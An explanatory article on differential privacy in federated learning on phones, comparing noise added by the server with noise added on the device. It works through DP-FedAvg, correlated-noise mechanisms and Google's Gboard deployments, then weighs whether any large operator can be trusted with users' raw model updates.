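# Local and central differential privacy in federated learning on phones, and whether any server can be trusted with the data

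## Federated learning on phones and the question of who adds the noise

Federated learning trains a machine learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations who hold it. In the cross-device form, a server coordinates very many phones to train one shared model. Google uses this form for its Gboard keyboard, and Apple uses it for its QuickType keyboard and its "Hey Siri" voice classifier. Each phone uses what its owner has typed or said to compute a change to the model, and sends only that change to the server.

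The changes still carry information about the owner, so engineers hide each person's part in them with random noise. Differential privacy (DP) is the standard mathematical measure of how well the noise does this. The server can add the noise after collecting the changes, or each phone can add noise before sending anything. Adding noise at the server reduces accuracy much less, but every participant then has to trust whoever runs the server. People disagree about whether an operator with millions of users can earn that trust.

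### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), the population is typically a million to ten billion devices, of which 50 to 5,000 take part in any one round. Training typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

At the start of each round, the server picks a cohort of available phones, usually ones that are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. It sends them a small training program and the current model, which is a long list of numbers called weights. Each phone runs the program on its own data, which changes the weights slightly, and then subtracts the old weights from the new ones to get its update. Some phones drop out during the round (5% or more is normal). The server averages the updates it receives, applies the average to the shared model and begins the next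 round.

Keeping the raw data on the phone does not guarantee privacy, because the phone sends out a model update computed from the data, and an attacker can sometimes recover the data from the update. *No More Guessing* (2026) describes such an attack by a server that tampers with the model it sends out.

### What differential privacy bounds

Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as a training run with added noise, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

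Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

When δ is zero, no output is more than e^ε times as likely with one dataset as with the other. Randomised response, a survey method from 1965, is a simple example. An interviewer wants to know how many people took illegal drugs last week. Each respondent tosses a coin in private, tells the truth on heads, and on tails tosses again and answers yes or no according to the second coin. A drug user then says yes with probability 75% and a non-user with probability 25%. The ratio is three, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. A single yes doesn't prove that the respondent took drugs, but the interviewer can still estimate the total. If 400 of 1,000 people say yes, about 250 of those answers came from the second coin. That leaves about 150 yeses among about 500 truthful answers, or 30%.

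Suppose an observer knows everyone's data except one person's and has narrowed the truth down to D or D′. The observer has some initial suspicion about which is true and revises it after seeing the output. By Bayes' rule, the odds can change by a factor of at most e^ε, which is 2.7 at ε = 1 and 2,981 at ε = 8. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a doctoral thesis, describes this as a limit on how far a gambler's betting odds can shift.

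| Suspicion before seeing the output | Highest possible afterwards at ε = 1 | Highest possible afterwards at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 99.97% |
| 10% | 23% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 96.8% |

The same limit applies to detection rates, which *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) uses. If the observer accepts a false alarm rate of 5%, blind guessing catches 5% of the true cases. A test can catch at most 13.6% of them at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8.

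Against this observer, then, ε = 8 formally excludes almost nothing. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, nonetheless call values below ten reasonable and reserve "strong" for values under one. The argument for larger values is that real attackers know less and face a harder guess than one between two candidates. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, extends randomised response to a choice among 3,790 emoji, where ε must reach about 9.33 for the reported emoji to be the true one 75% of the time. For a yes-or-no question, ε = 1.1 gives the same rate. The argument fairly describes what usually happens, but it depends on the attacker's ignorance, which the formula does not guarantee.

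Federated training often uses Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, which cannot meet the definition with δ = 0 at any finite ε, because the ratio of probabilities grows without limit far out in the tails of the curve. Outputs that far out almost never occur, and a small δ allows for them. This δ has to be very small, because a procedure that published the complete record of one person chosen at random from n people would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest a δ below 1/n for a dataset of size n, for example 1/n^1.1, which is about 2.5 in ten million when n is one million.

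"One person's data" also needs a definition. Under example-level protection, D and D′ differ in one record, such as one message. That does little for someone who has typed the same bank account number in fifty messages. Federated learning on phones normally aims for user-level protection, where D and D′ differ in everything one person contributed. Strictly, the unit is the client, which is one device, so a person with two phones counts as two people.

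### Clipping, noise and the running total

Noise can hide a person only if there is a limit on how much that person can change the result. Clipping sets the limit. If Δ is a phone's update and C is the chosen bound, the clipped update is

Δ′ = Δ · min(1, C/‖Δ‖),

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the update taken as a vector. With C = 1, an update of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size and an update of length 0.5 passes unchanged. Under central DP the server adds the clipped updates together and then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier, and for a single release it alone fixes the strength of the guarantee, since doubling the bound doubles the noise along with it.

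A person's data is rarely used for only one release, and the privacy loss adds up with each use, a property known as composition. If two procedures with independent noise each satisfy ε-differential privacy, an observer who sees both outputs can multiply the two ratios, which gives a bound of e^ε times e^ε, or e^(2ε). *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (Wang, Charles and colleagues, 2021) points out that phones in cross-device training typically have no identifier and may take part only once. Rare participation keeps the total loss down, but a server that cannot recognise a phone has trouble counting how often it has used that phone's data.

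Adding up the ε values greatly overstates the privacy loss over a long run. Zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which Bun and Steinke introduced in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016), gives a tighter bound. It measures how far apart the two output distributions are by their Rényi divergence, an average that gives more weight to extreme ratios as its order α rises. The divergence must be at most ρα for every α above 1, so a smaller ρ means stronger privacy. Gaussian noise with noise multiplier σ has ρ = 1/(2σ²), the ρ values of successive releases add up, and ρ-zCDP implies (ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), δ)-DP.

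Suppose a phone takes part in 100 rounds with a noise multiplier of 10. Each round has a privacy loss of ρ = 0.005, which converts to ε ≈ 0.53 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Adding the ε and δ values over all 100 rounds gives ε ≈ 53 at δ = 10⁻⁴. With the same noise, adding the ρ values first gives ρ = 0.5, which converts to ε ≈ 5.8 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

Even a single conversion from zCDP to (ε, δ) loses information. For its 2020 redistricting data, the US Census Bureau published ε = 19.61 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, which by itself allows near-certain detection. Terada and colleagues used the underlying zCDP guarantee, ρ ≈ 2.63, and found that an observer who accepts 1% false alarms does no better than against a pure ε of about 4.25. That limits detection to roughly 70%, which is weak protection but much stronger than 19.61 suggests. This is a reason to compare long training runs by ρ where developers publish it.

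### Two observers

The definition applies to whatever one treats as the output of M, and in federated learning the two natural choices are the model and the stream of messages from the phones. A finished keyboard model may be on hundreds of millions of phones, and anyone willing to take the software apart can study it. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) also counts the participating clients among those who can observe the model, since they see the state of training from round to round. The messages can be read by the company that runs the server, an employee with administrator access, or an intruder who has obtained the same access.

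In central DP, the guarantee applies to the released model. The server receives the updates, sums them, adds the noise and releases only the noised result. This protects the data from anyone who sees only that result, but not from the server, which has held every update in the clear. The server is therefore called a trusted curator, because everyone relies on it to add the noise properly, keep the raw updates to itself and use them for nothing else. Good security at the server does not remove the need for this trust. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes security, which controls who can get at data, from privacy in the sense of DP, which controls what people can infer from a release. For example, encrypting the updates on the way to the server keeps strangers from reading them, but the operator can still read them on arrival.

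Under local DP, the privacy guarantee applies to the message each phone sends. The phone clips its update and adds noise before anything leaves the device, and the DP inequality has to hold for any two sets of data that the phone might contain. Randomised response works the same way, since respondents flip the coin themselves. According to OpenDP's *The Local Model*, an entry in a public registry, the protection holds even if the message is intercepted in transit. It also carries over to the model, because no later computation on a noised message can undo the guarantee. Local DP reduces accuracy because each phone must add enough noise to hide its owner unaided, whereas noise added once at the server covers a whole cohort.

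Local and central guarantees are hard to compare by ε alone because they often cover different changes to the data. Local DP limits the effect of replacing a phone's data with any other data. Central guarantees often limit only the effect of adding or removing that data, and Ponomareva and colleagues count the replacement version as about twice as strong for the same ε.

A much larger gap comes from the choice of observer. Cyffers computes the privacy budget twice for a single federated algorithm in which every phone adds Gaussian noise of the same size. If the phones' messages satisfy ε, the released model satisfies roughly ε/√n for n participants, a hundredfold difference with 10,000 phones. Cyffers concludes that the trust assumptions deserve more scrutiny than the exact value of ε, and that nobody should dismiss a local method merely because its ε is large. Both conclusions seem right,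 but a large local ε still guarantees little protection against the server, even if the released model is well protected. Avent and colleagues had earlier described systems that give the server's administrator one ε and the analysts who use the results a smaller one. Ponomareva and colleagues report that in practice developers publish the central figure, so readers should assume that an unlabelled ε for a federated system doesn't measure protection against the server.

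### How badly the server might behave

An untrusted server may be honest-but-curious or malicious. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) assumes this kind of server. A malicious server may also break the protocol. It can send out a model designed to make updates reveal more, as in *No More Guessing*, where the phones apply whatever weights arrive without checking them, or it can group a real client with fake ones.

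Central DP protects against neither kind of server, since even one that follows the protocol sees the raw updates. Local DP protects against both as long as the phone clips its own update and adds its own noise, because the privacy bound on its message holds whatever model the phone has received. In designs between central and local, where phones and server both help hide the updates, the protection can depend heavily on which kind of server one assumes.

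Local DP still requires trust in the app that adds the noise. In the threat model of *DataGuard* (2026), the party that aggregates the updates controls both the central server and the training application on clients' devices. This is the usual arrangement for phone keyboards, where the company that receives the updates also writes the app. A dishonest company could ship an app that leaves out the noise, and the phone's owner would see no difference.

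## Central privacy: noise added by the server

The usual recipe for training under central DP is DP-FedAvg, a private version of federated averaging, which McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) at Google set out in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*. One round goes as follows:

1. The server picks each of the N phones in the population independently with probability p, which gives a cohort of about n = pN phones.
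2. Each chosen phone trains the current model w on its own data and clips its update to length C.
3. The server sums the clipped updates and adds Gaussian noise to the sum.
4. The server divides the noised sum by n and adds the result to the model.

As a formula,

w_new = w + (1/n) · (Σ Δ′ᵢ + σC·z),

where z is a vector of independent standard Gaussian draws. The divisor is the expected cohort size, because the actual headcount changes when a person joins or leaves, and the server would need extra noise to hide that as well.

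The noise that reaches the model has standard deviation σC/n. One person can change the sum by at most C, however many others are in it, so the server adds the same amount of noise to a sum of 100 updates as to a sum of 10,000. After dividing by n, the average of 10,000 updates has a hundredth of the noise. Averaging doesn't shrink the effect of habits that many users share, so a large cohort makes them easier to learn without weakening privacy.

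An operator can also keep the noise in the model fixed and use the larger cohort to strengthen the privacy guarantee. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared a cohort of 500 and a noise multiplier of 0.54 with a cohort of 6,500 and a multiplier of 7. The ratio of noise multiplier to cohort size, σ/n, is about the same in both, and the models were about equally accurate. The privacy loss ρ from taking part once is 1.7 in the small cohort and 0.01 in the large one, a 170-fold reduction. But each round with the large cohort uses thirteen times as many phones, so each phone takes part thirteen times as often. Over a whole run with independent noise, the reduction is therefore closer to thirteenfold.

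McMahan and colleagues tested DP-FedAvg on a public dataset of 763,430 users, training a model to predict the next word. Every noised run in the table below has a noise multiplier of 1. The accuracies of the noised runs are estimates from models trained with the same amount of noise on the average of the users' updates.

| Users per round | Clipping bound C | Noise on the average, σC/n | ε at δ = 10⁻⁹ | Correct first guesses |
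|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 0 | no guarantee | 17.62% |
| 5,000 | 15 | 0.003 | 4.6 | 17.49% |
| 1,667 | 10 | 0.006 | 2.3 | 17.04% |
| 1,250 | 15 | 0.012 | 2.0 | 16.33% |

The run with 5,000 users nearly matched the model without noise, at about sixty times the computation.

### Random sampling, and why phones rule it out

In the table, ε falls as the cohort shrinks, even though the noise multiplier stays the same. This is due to privacy amplification by sampling, in which a person is harder to detect if the server probably didn't pick them.

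Suppose one round is ε-differentially private for the people in the cohort, and the server picks each person with probability p. Compare a population that includes a certain person with one that does not. With probability 1 − p the server leaves the person out, and the output then has exactly the same distribution in both cases. With probability p the person is in, and any output is at most e^ε times as likely. Overall the ratio is at most 1 − p + p·e^ε, so the round satisfies

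ε̂ = ln(1 + p(e^ε − 1)),

and δ shrinks to pδ. With p = 0.001, an ε of 1 becomes 0.0017, an ε of 8 becomes 1.4 and an ε of 20 becomes 13.1. For small ε, sampling divides the privacy loss by about 1/p. For large ε it only subtracts ln(1/p), here about 6.9.

Hiding which rounds a user takes part in can greatly reduce ε over a long run. McMahan and colleagues calculate that with a million users, about 1,000 per round and a noise multiplier of 1, ε is 1.28 after 1,000 rounds. An average user takes part once in that time. If an observer knew in which round, ε for that one appearance would be about 6 at the same δ, by the zCDP conversion.

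This calculation requires that the server select each person with a known probability and that an observer not learn whom it selected. Phones don't allow selection with known probabilities, because they check in only when idle, charging and on Wi-Fi. The size of the pool changes with the time of day, and the server has to choose from whichever phones are there. Someone who charges a phone on home Wi-Fi every night may be far more likely than average to be selected. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's older training system favoured phones that were available more often or at unpopular times. *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) describes an extreme case. If a round needs 1,000 phones and only 1,000 are available, the server must either take them all, which leaves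 no randomness, or wait.

Google first ran DP-FedAvg on phones in 2020. The server clipped the phones' updates and added noise as the algorithm requires, and tests ruled out some forms of memorization, but McMahan and Thakurta acknowledge that the resulting model had no meaningful formal guarantee. Researchers had proposed random check-ins, in which each phone decides at random when to take part, as a way to get such a guarantee. This method would have required complex changes to Google's production system, and it still depends on a large number of phones being available.

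### Noise that cancels across rounds

*Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2021) presents DP-FTRL, an algorithm that does not rely on random sampling. It is based on an older optimisation method called "follow the regularized leader". Its privacy guarantee holds for any order of the data, even one chosen by an adversary. To make up for losing the privacy amplification that sampling provides, the server correlates the noise from one round to the next.

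The method works because the model after several rounds is the starting model plus the sum of all the averaged updates, so errors in a single update matter less than errors in the running total. With independent noise, the variance of the running total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the server stores the noise it added, it can subtract part of it in later rounds, so less noise builds up in the total.

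Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, describe a simple family of such schemes, and three rounds are enough to see one at work. Let g₁, g₂ and g₃ be the summed updates, with clipping bound 1, and let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be independent noise of variance 1. The server cancels half of each round's noise in the next round:

- Round 1: g₁ + z₁
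- Round 2: g₂ + z₂ − ½z₁
- Round 3: g₃ + z₃ − ½z₂

The three releases add up to g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + ½z₁ + ½z₂ + z₃. The noise in this total has variance ¼ + ¼ + 1 = 1.5, whereas independent noise would give 3.

The server has to give up part of that reduction in noise to protect privacy, because an observer can undo the cancellation. Adding half of the first release to the second gives g₂ + ½g₁ + z₂, which removes z₁ and leaves a second view of g₁, at half strength and under fresh noise. The same step on the third release gives another view at quarter strength. Together the three views reveal as much about g₁ as one full-strength view magnified by √(1 + ¼ + 1/16), or about 1.15. To restore the original guarantee, the server must scale up all its noise by that factor, which brings the variance of the total to 1.97, still about a third less than 3.

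The releases in rounds 2 and 3 are now noisier than they would be with independent noise (variance 1.64 instead of 1), yet the model is more accurate. Cancelling all of the previous noise would leave only z₃ in the total, but the observer would get three full-strength views of g₁, and the corrected variance would be 3 again.

The advantage of correlated noise grows with the number of rounds. If each phone takes part once in T rounds, Pillutla and colleagues show that cancelling a fraction 1 − 1/√T of the previous round's noise keeps the variance of the total to about √T, compared with T for independent noise. For 2,000 rounds, that is about 45 compared with 2,000.

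Kairouz and colleagues used a different pattern, tree aggregation. The server arranges the rounds as the leaves of a binary tree. Each node holds the sum of the updates below it, and the server adds noise to each node once. With 1,024 rounds, any running total is the sum of at most ten nodes, and each update is included in eleven nodes. At equal privacy, the variance of the total is then at most 10 × 11 = 110, compared with 1,024 for independent noise.

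Both patterns are cases of matrix factorization. Stack the summed updates of all rounds as the rows of a matrix G. The running totals are AG, where A has ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it. Split A into a product BE. The server releases

B(EG + Z) = AG + BZ,

where Z is independent noise. The matrix E determines how much an observer can learn about one update, and so how large Z must be, while B determines how much of Z ends up in the model. Independent noise is the case where E is the identity matrix. Engineers can search numerically for the split with the least total error, and Choquette-Choo, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) proved in *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* that correlation improves on independent noise in ways that depend on the learning problem. The simple schemes remain useful too. According to *DP-λCGD* (2026),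 correlating each round's noise only with the previous round's is competitive with much heavier factorizations, and takes essentially no more memory than independent noise.

Random sampling still helps when the server adds correlated noise. In a test on the image dataset CIFAR-10 that Pillutla and colleagues reproduce, independent noise with sampling did better than correlated noise without it when ε was below about 3, and worse at higher ε. Combining correlated noise with sampling was best at every privacy budget. A phone system that cannot sample at random therefore loses some accuracy, mostly when it aims for a small ε.

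### How often a phone takes part

So far each phone has taken part only once. When a phone returns, its old update still affects later releases and the new one adds to it, so the privacy loss depends on how many times the phone takes part and how far apart those times are. The three-round example shows the effect of both. The table gives the variance of the noise in the final total at equal privacy, assuming the worst case, where the phone sends the same update each time.

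| Rounds in which the phone takes part | Independent noise | Half-cancelling noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.97 |
| 1 and 3 | 6 | 4.22 |
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 5.72 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 9 | 9.47 |

If a phone joins two rounds in a row, noise cancellation loses nearly all its benefit, and if it joins every round, cancellation does worse than independent noise. Pillutla and colleagues prove more generally that if any phone may join every round, no correlated scheme has a smaller worst-case error than independent noise. The privacy accounting is also easy to get wrong. Kairouz and colleagues had to correct the conference version of their paper, which overlooked that one user can contribute more than once to the same node of the tree. After the correction, DP-FTRL overtook DP training with sampling in long runs only at a larger ε than they had first reported.

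A deployed system therefore has to limit how many times each phone takes part and enforce a minimum gap between those times. The server usually cannot recognise a returning phone, so the phone keeps track. After taking part, it starts a timer and doesn't offer itself again for that model until the timer runs out, for example after three days. The number of phones limits how long the wait can be. With a million phones and 6,500 per round, every phone has taken part after about 153 rounds, so a run of 3,000 rounds needs some phones to take part about twenty times. Xu and colleagues found strong privacy guarantees hard to reach in such cases.

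### The Gboard models

In February 2022 Google announced a next-word model for Spanish-language users of Gboard, trained with DP-FTRL. McMahan and Thakurta described it as, to their knowledge, the first production neural network trained directly on user data with a formal DP guarantee. The model had about 1.3 million parameters. Training took 2,000 rounds over six days, with 6,500 phones per round, and each phone could take part at most once in 24 hours. The privacy budget was ρ = 0.81.

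Xu and colleagues later retrained the model with a 144-hour timer. The minimum separation rose from 313 rounds to 526, ρ fell to 0.35, and predictions improved slightly. By then Google had launched more than twenty Gboard language models with DP guarantees and required DP for new ones. All of them used a cohort of 6,500 and a noise multiplier of 7, so the differences in ρ in the table come from training length and participation patterns.

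| Next-word model | Estimated population (millions) | Rounds | Minimum separation (rounds) | Most turns per phone | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 | 530 | 54 | 8 | 1.86 |
| English (US) | 13 | 2,800 | 371 | 7 | 1.31 |
| German | 3.24 | 930 | 212 | 4 | 0.48 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 | 3,600 | 909 | 3 | 0.45 |
| Spanish (Spain) | 4.21 | 1,900 | 526 | 3 | 0.35 |

Small populations tend to get weaker protection, because the same people have to take part in training again sooner. The loss in quality was slight. In live tests, users picked the US English model's suggestions 0.39% less often than those of its non-private predecessor, and the Brazilian model's 0.18% more often. Pretraining on public web text cut training by about 1,000 rounds.

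Across all these models, ρ ranged from 0.25 to 1.86, or ε from 4.49 to 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. As with the census figures, ε makes the guarantee look weaker than it is. Because the noise is Gaussian, the detection rates can be calculated directly. An observer who knows everyone else's data and accepts 5% false alarms can detect a phone's participation at most 17% of the time at ρ = 0.25, which is real protection, but up to 61% of the time at ρ = 1.86.

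Better factorizations have since reduced the budgets. In *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024) report that replacing tree aggregation with BandMF, a numerically optimized factorization, cut one production model's ρ from 0.52 to 0.24 with everything else unchanged. But BandMF requires engineers to guess the number of rounds and the separation in advance, and the server has to store hundreds of past noise vectors, each as large as the model. Their mechanism, BLT, keeps about four running summaries of past noise, which fade with time, and subtracts a weighted mix of them in each round. In production tests, BLT clearly beat tree aggregation and roughly matched BandMF.

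Each published ρ covers one device's data in one training run. It leaves out the runs Google used to tune settings, the choice of which version to release, and other models trained on the same typing. The German next-word model has ρ = 0.48, and a separate German model that re-ranks candidate words has ρ = 0.89. A phone that contributed to both has a combined budget of 1.37.

### What the server still sees

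The guarantee covers the whole sequence of noised models, including those sent to phones during training. Like any central guarantee, it does not protect the data from the server itself, and Xu and colleagues state in their privacy report that the service provider "is trusted to correctly implement the mechanism". With correlated noise, the server must store past noise, or the means to regenerate it, to cancel it later, and must keep this record secret along with the raw updates. Anyone who obtained the record could subtract the noise from successive models and recover the exact total for each round, though not the individual updates.

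Google uses internal controls to protect unaggregated updates. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023), a team separate from Gboard runs the training service, which neither logs these updates nor grants access to them. Google enforces this with access lists, code review and a rule that more than one person must approve sensitive actions. The paper explains that Google put central DP first because a released model can be attacked in more ways than an isolated server. That priority is sensible against an outside attacker or a single dishonest employee, but it gives no assurance about Google itself, which sets the access rules and could change them.

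Google has also trained some of these models, including the US English model with ρ = 0.25, with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that hides individual updates from a server that follows the protocol. Even then, a phone's owner could inspect the app on the device with substantial effort but could not verify what ran on the server, as Daly and colleagues write of the older system.

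## The argument that large deployments have no trusted curator

Central DP leaves the server holding every raw update, so a phone owner who wants protection from the server has to trust the company that runs it. Several researchers doubt that a company with hundreds of millions of users can deserve this trust. Steinke (2020), in *Multi-Central Differential Privacy*, puts the doubt cautiously: central DP needs an aggregator that everybody trusts, and "such a universally trusted entity may not exist". Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

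1. A central guarantee limits what outsiders can learn from the released model. It does not limit what the curator can learn.
2. Users are therefore safe from the curator only if it adds the noise correctly, keeps no raw updates, uses them for nothing else, and goes on like this for years.
3. A company with hundreds of millions of users faces breaches, dishonest employees, legal demands, new owners and new purposes, and its users live under many governments.
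4. So no such company can be a curator that all its users have reason to trust.
5. So only noise added on the phone protects them.

Step 1 is true by definition. The other steps are about whether users need that protection and where they could get it.

The word "trusted" causes some confusion because engineers call a party trusted when a guarantee depends on its good behaviour, whether or not anyone has reason to expect it. Every central deployment has a trusted curator in that sense. The argument is that none of these curators is trustworthy. Whether that is true depends on how companies and governments behave.

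### What has happened to other holders of personal data

Holders of raw data on millions of people have run into each of the risks in step 3, though none of the cases below involved federated learning.

The genetic-testing company 23andMe illustrates two ways a curator can fail. In 2023 hackers took profile data on about 6.9 million of its customers. In March 2025 the company filed for bankruptcy, and that summer it sold its business, including the customers' genetic data, to a nonprofit led by its co-founder. Customers could ask the company to delete their data, but they could not choose the buyer. A curator's own staff can also misuse data. In 2022 a US jury convicted a former Twitter manager of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, after prosecutors showed that the manager had looked up contact details behind an account critical of the Saudi government. The textbook chapter *Differential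 Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) explains that under central DP one failure can expose every user, whereas an attacker who takes over a local-DP server gets only noisy reports.

Legal demands for data from Google's Location History are unusually well documented. The service logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres, and until July 2025 Google kept the logs in one central store. According to the US Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), over 500 million users worldwide had switched the service on. After a bank robbery in Virginia in 2019, police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to produce data on every phone within 150 metres of the bank around the time of the robbery, and eventually the names of three users. Google received its first such warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The Court ruled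 that obtaining the data is a search under the Fourth Amendment, and left a lower court to decide whether this search was reasonable.

By then Google had moved the logs onto users' devices, and it told the Court that it could no longer answer these warrants. This move supports the argument better than the warrants do, because Google protected its users by no longer holding their data. Other companies still hold such data. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), a post on a University of North Carolina blog, cites Starbucks, whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long it may keep customers' locations.

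A curator can also lose permission to add the noise. The US Census Bureau used central DP for its 2020 redistricting data. In June 2026 its parent department, the Department of Commerce, ordered that "Noise infusion shall not be used for any statistical product", as quoted in Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*. The order took effect immediately, without public comment, and overrode the statistical agencies' technical experts, according to *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026), from CCF, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

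That order governs new publications, but a curator that keeps the raw answers can also undo an old privacy guarantee. Georgetown CCF's *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) reports that Russell Vought, the White House budget director, released a strategy document in 2025 on republishing the 2020 census results without DP and without noncitizens in the count. If the government did this with exact figures, the old and new releases together would have no finite ε, whatever the bureau had promised in 2020. A collector using local DP could not do this because it never receives the exact answers.

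National borders make the problem worse. The Court's ruling binds American police but not other governments that can pressure a company. A user in one country has to rely on another country's courts or on the company's willingness to refuse.

These cases are only partly comparable to a federated server, because in all of them the holder had stored raw data for months or years. A federated server needs each update only until the round ends. The Spanish Gboard model described earlier went through 2,000 rounds in six days, or about four minutes per round, and Google's engineers say the training service does not log individual updates. If so, nobody could obtain last year's updates with a warrant. An insider or intruder present during the round could still read the updates, and the company could start logging them. Federated learning therefore makes it much easier for a company to keep its promise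 not to store updates, but users still cannot check that it does.

### What an update gives away

Someone might reply that the curator only ever sees updates, which are long lists of numbers and not the user's messages. For simple models this is no protection at all. Bhowmick, Duchi and colleagues (2018), in *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning*, a paper from Apple, point out that in any generalized linear model the gradient is a multiple of the user's own data. Such a model multiplies each entry of the data vector x by a weight, adds up the products to get ⟨θ, x⟩, and compares the result with the right answer y. Its loss has the form

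ℓ(θ; x, y) = φ(⟨θ, x⟩, y),

and by the chain rule its gradient is

∇ℓ = φ′(⟨θ, x⟩, y) · x = c · x,

where φ′ is the derivative of φ in its first argument and c is a single number.

In a spam filter that uses logistic regression, x counts how often each vocabulary word appears in a message, and c is the predicted probability of spam minus the true label (1 for spam, 0 otherwise). If the model gives a harmless message a 70% probability of being spam, c = 0.7. If that message contains "clinic" twice and "Tuesday" once, the gradient cx is 1.4 at "clinic", 0.7 at "Tuesday" and zero at every other word. The server can read off which words the message contains and in what proportions.

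Clipping does not hide the proportions of the word counts, because it multiplies the whole vector by one number. Training on several messages helps somewhat, because the update is then a weighted sum of their word counts. It still reveals which words the user typed, but no longer which of them appeared in the same message.

Neural networks mix the data more thoroughly, but researchers have rebuilt training data from their gradients too. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) review the main results in *Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*. Zhu's group showed with an attack called Deep Leakage from Gradients that someone who holds the gradient can recover the data it was computed from. Geiping's group then obtained better reconstructions, and Yin's group developed an attack that uses updates from several rounds.

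Zhang and Xu give a condition under which exact recovery is impossible. If a phone trains a model with d parameters on a batch of B examples of p numbers each, and Bp is larger than d, the server has fewer equations than unknowns. Under the paper's smoothness assumptions, other batches close to the real one then produce exactly the same update. For a model with a million parameters and colour images of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 numbers each), the batch must contain at least 326 images, so the theorem does not rule out exact recovery from a phone that trains on a few dozen. Even above the threshold, Zhang and Xu state that their theorem does not rule out an accurate approximate reconstruction, and a blurred copy of a photograph may be enough for an attacker.

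Their analysis covers an honest-but-curious server, which has to work with whatever model the training produces. A malicious server can choose the model it sends out to make the updates more revealing, as in the tampering attack mentioned at the start. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (Talwar, Jina and colleagues, 2024), also from Apple, cites a long line of research in which an adversarial server compromises individual privacy in some commonly used setups.

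The same literature also supports the curator, or at least weak local noise, because an attacker who knows little can fail even at a large ε. Bhowmick and colleagues consider an update of length one that points in a uniformly random direction in d dimensions. They show that if ε is at most d − ln 2, any ε-differentially private copy of the update has an average error comparable to the length of the update itself. For a model with a million parameters, even with an ε in the thousands, an onlooker who starts out knowing nothing about the update would be unable to reconstruct it accurately.

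A keyboard company knows more than that onlooker. It knows which words are common, and it may have other data on the same person. The bound still establishes that users who want protection from a curious server need some local noise, though not necessarily a small ε. How much they need depends on what the company already knows, which nobody outside it can measure.

### How Apple and Google describe their own servers

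Engineers at both companies describe their servers much as the critics do. Bhowmick and colleagues say that trust in a central analyst "may be undesirable or even untenable", because the analyst has almost unlimited access to users' data. Their example of a curious onlooker is an employee of the company that trains the model. They list easier compliance with regulation and less exposure to hacking among the benefits of local privacy. Talwar and colleagues say that natural ways of building private federated learning require "a fair amount of trust in the server". Their own design splits each phone's data among two or more servers, at least one of which must be honest.

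Daly and colleagues at Google write that the server in the company's older training system "was untrusted and could directly access client uploads", and give this as the reason for adding secure aggregation and distributed DP. The Gboard privacy report quoted earlier, however, describes the service provider as trusted. The two descriptions are compatible because the published privacy budget held only if the server did its job, while the engineers designed other parts of the system on the assumption that it might not.

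In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026), two more Google researchers, describe a principle of reducing the trust that users must place in any single entity. They apply it even to the protected hardware that Google now uses for such work, because they expect researchers to keep finding weaknesses in it.

Engineers can assume a server is untrusted when designing a system even if that server has never leaked anything, so these statements are not admissions of wrongdoing. A company also gains from having less access, since it cannot hand over or lose data it never held. The statements do weaken the reply that worry about the curator is merely theoretical, because both companies thought the risk serious enough to spend years of engineering on it.

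### The operator also writes the phone's software

Step 5 moves the noise to the phone, but the company that runs the server usually writes the app too, and could leave the noise out. According to this objection, local DP requires as much trust in the company as central DP does, and is less accurate.

The objection is partly right, since local and central differential privacy both depend on the company's code. But phone owners can inspect only the code that runs on the phone. If a company removes the noise from its app, the evidence is in software distributed to millions of people, including professionals who reverse-engineer apps. Removing the noise on a server leaves no evidence outside the company.

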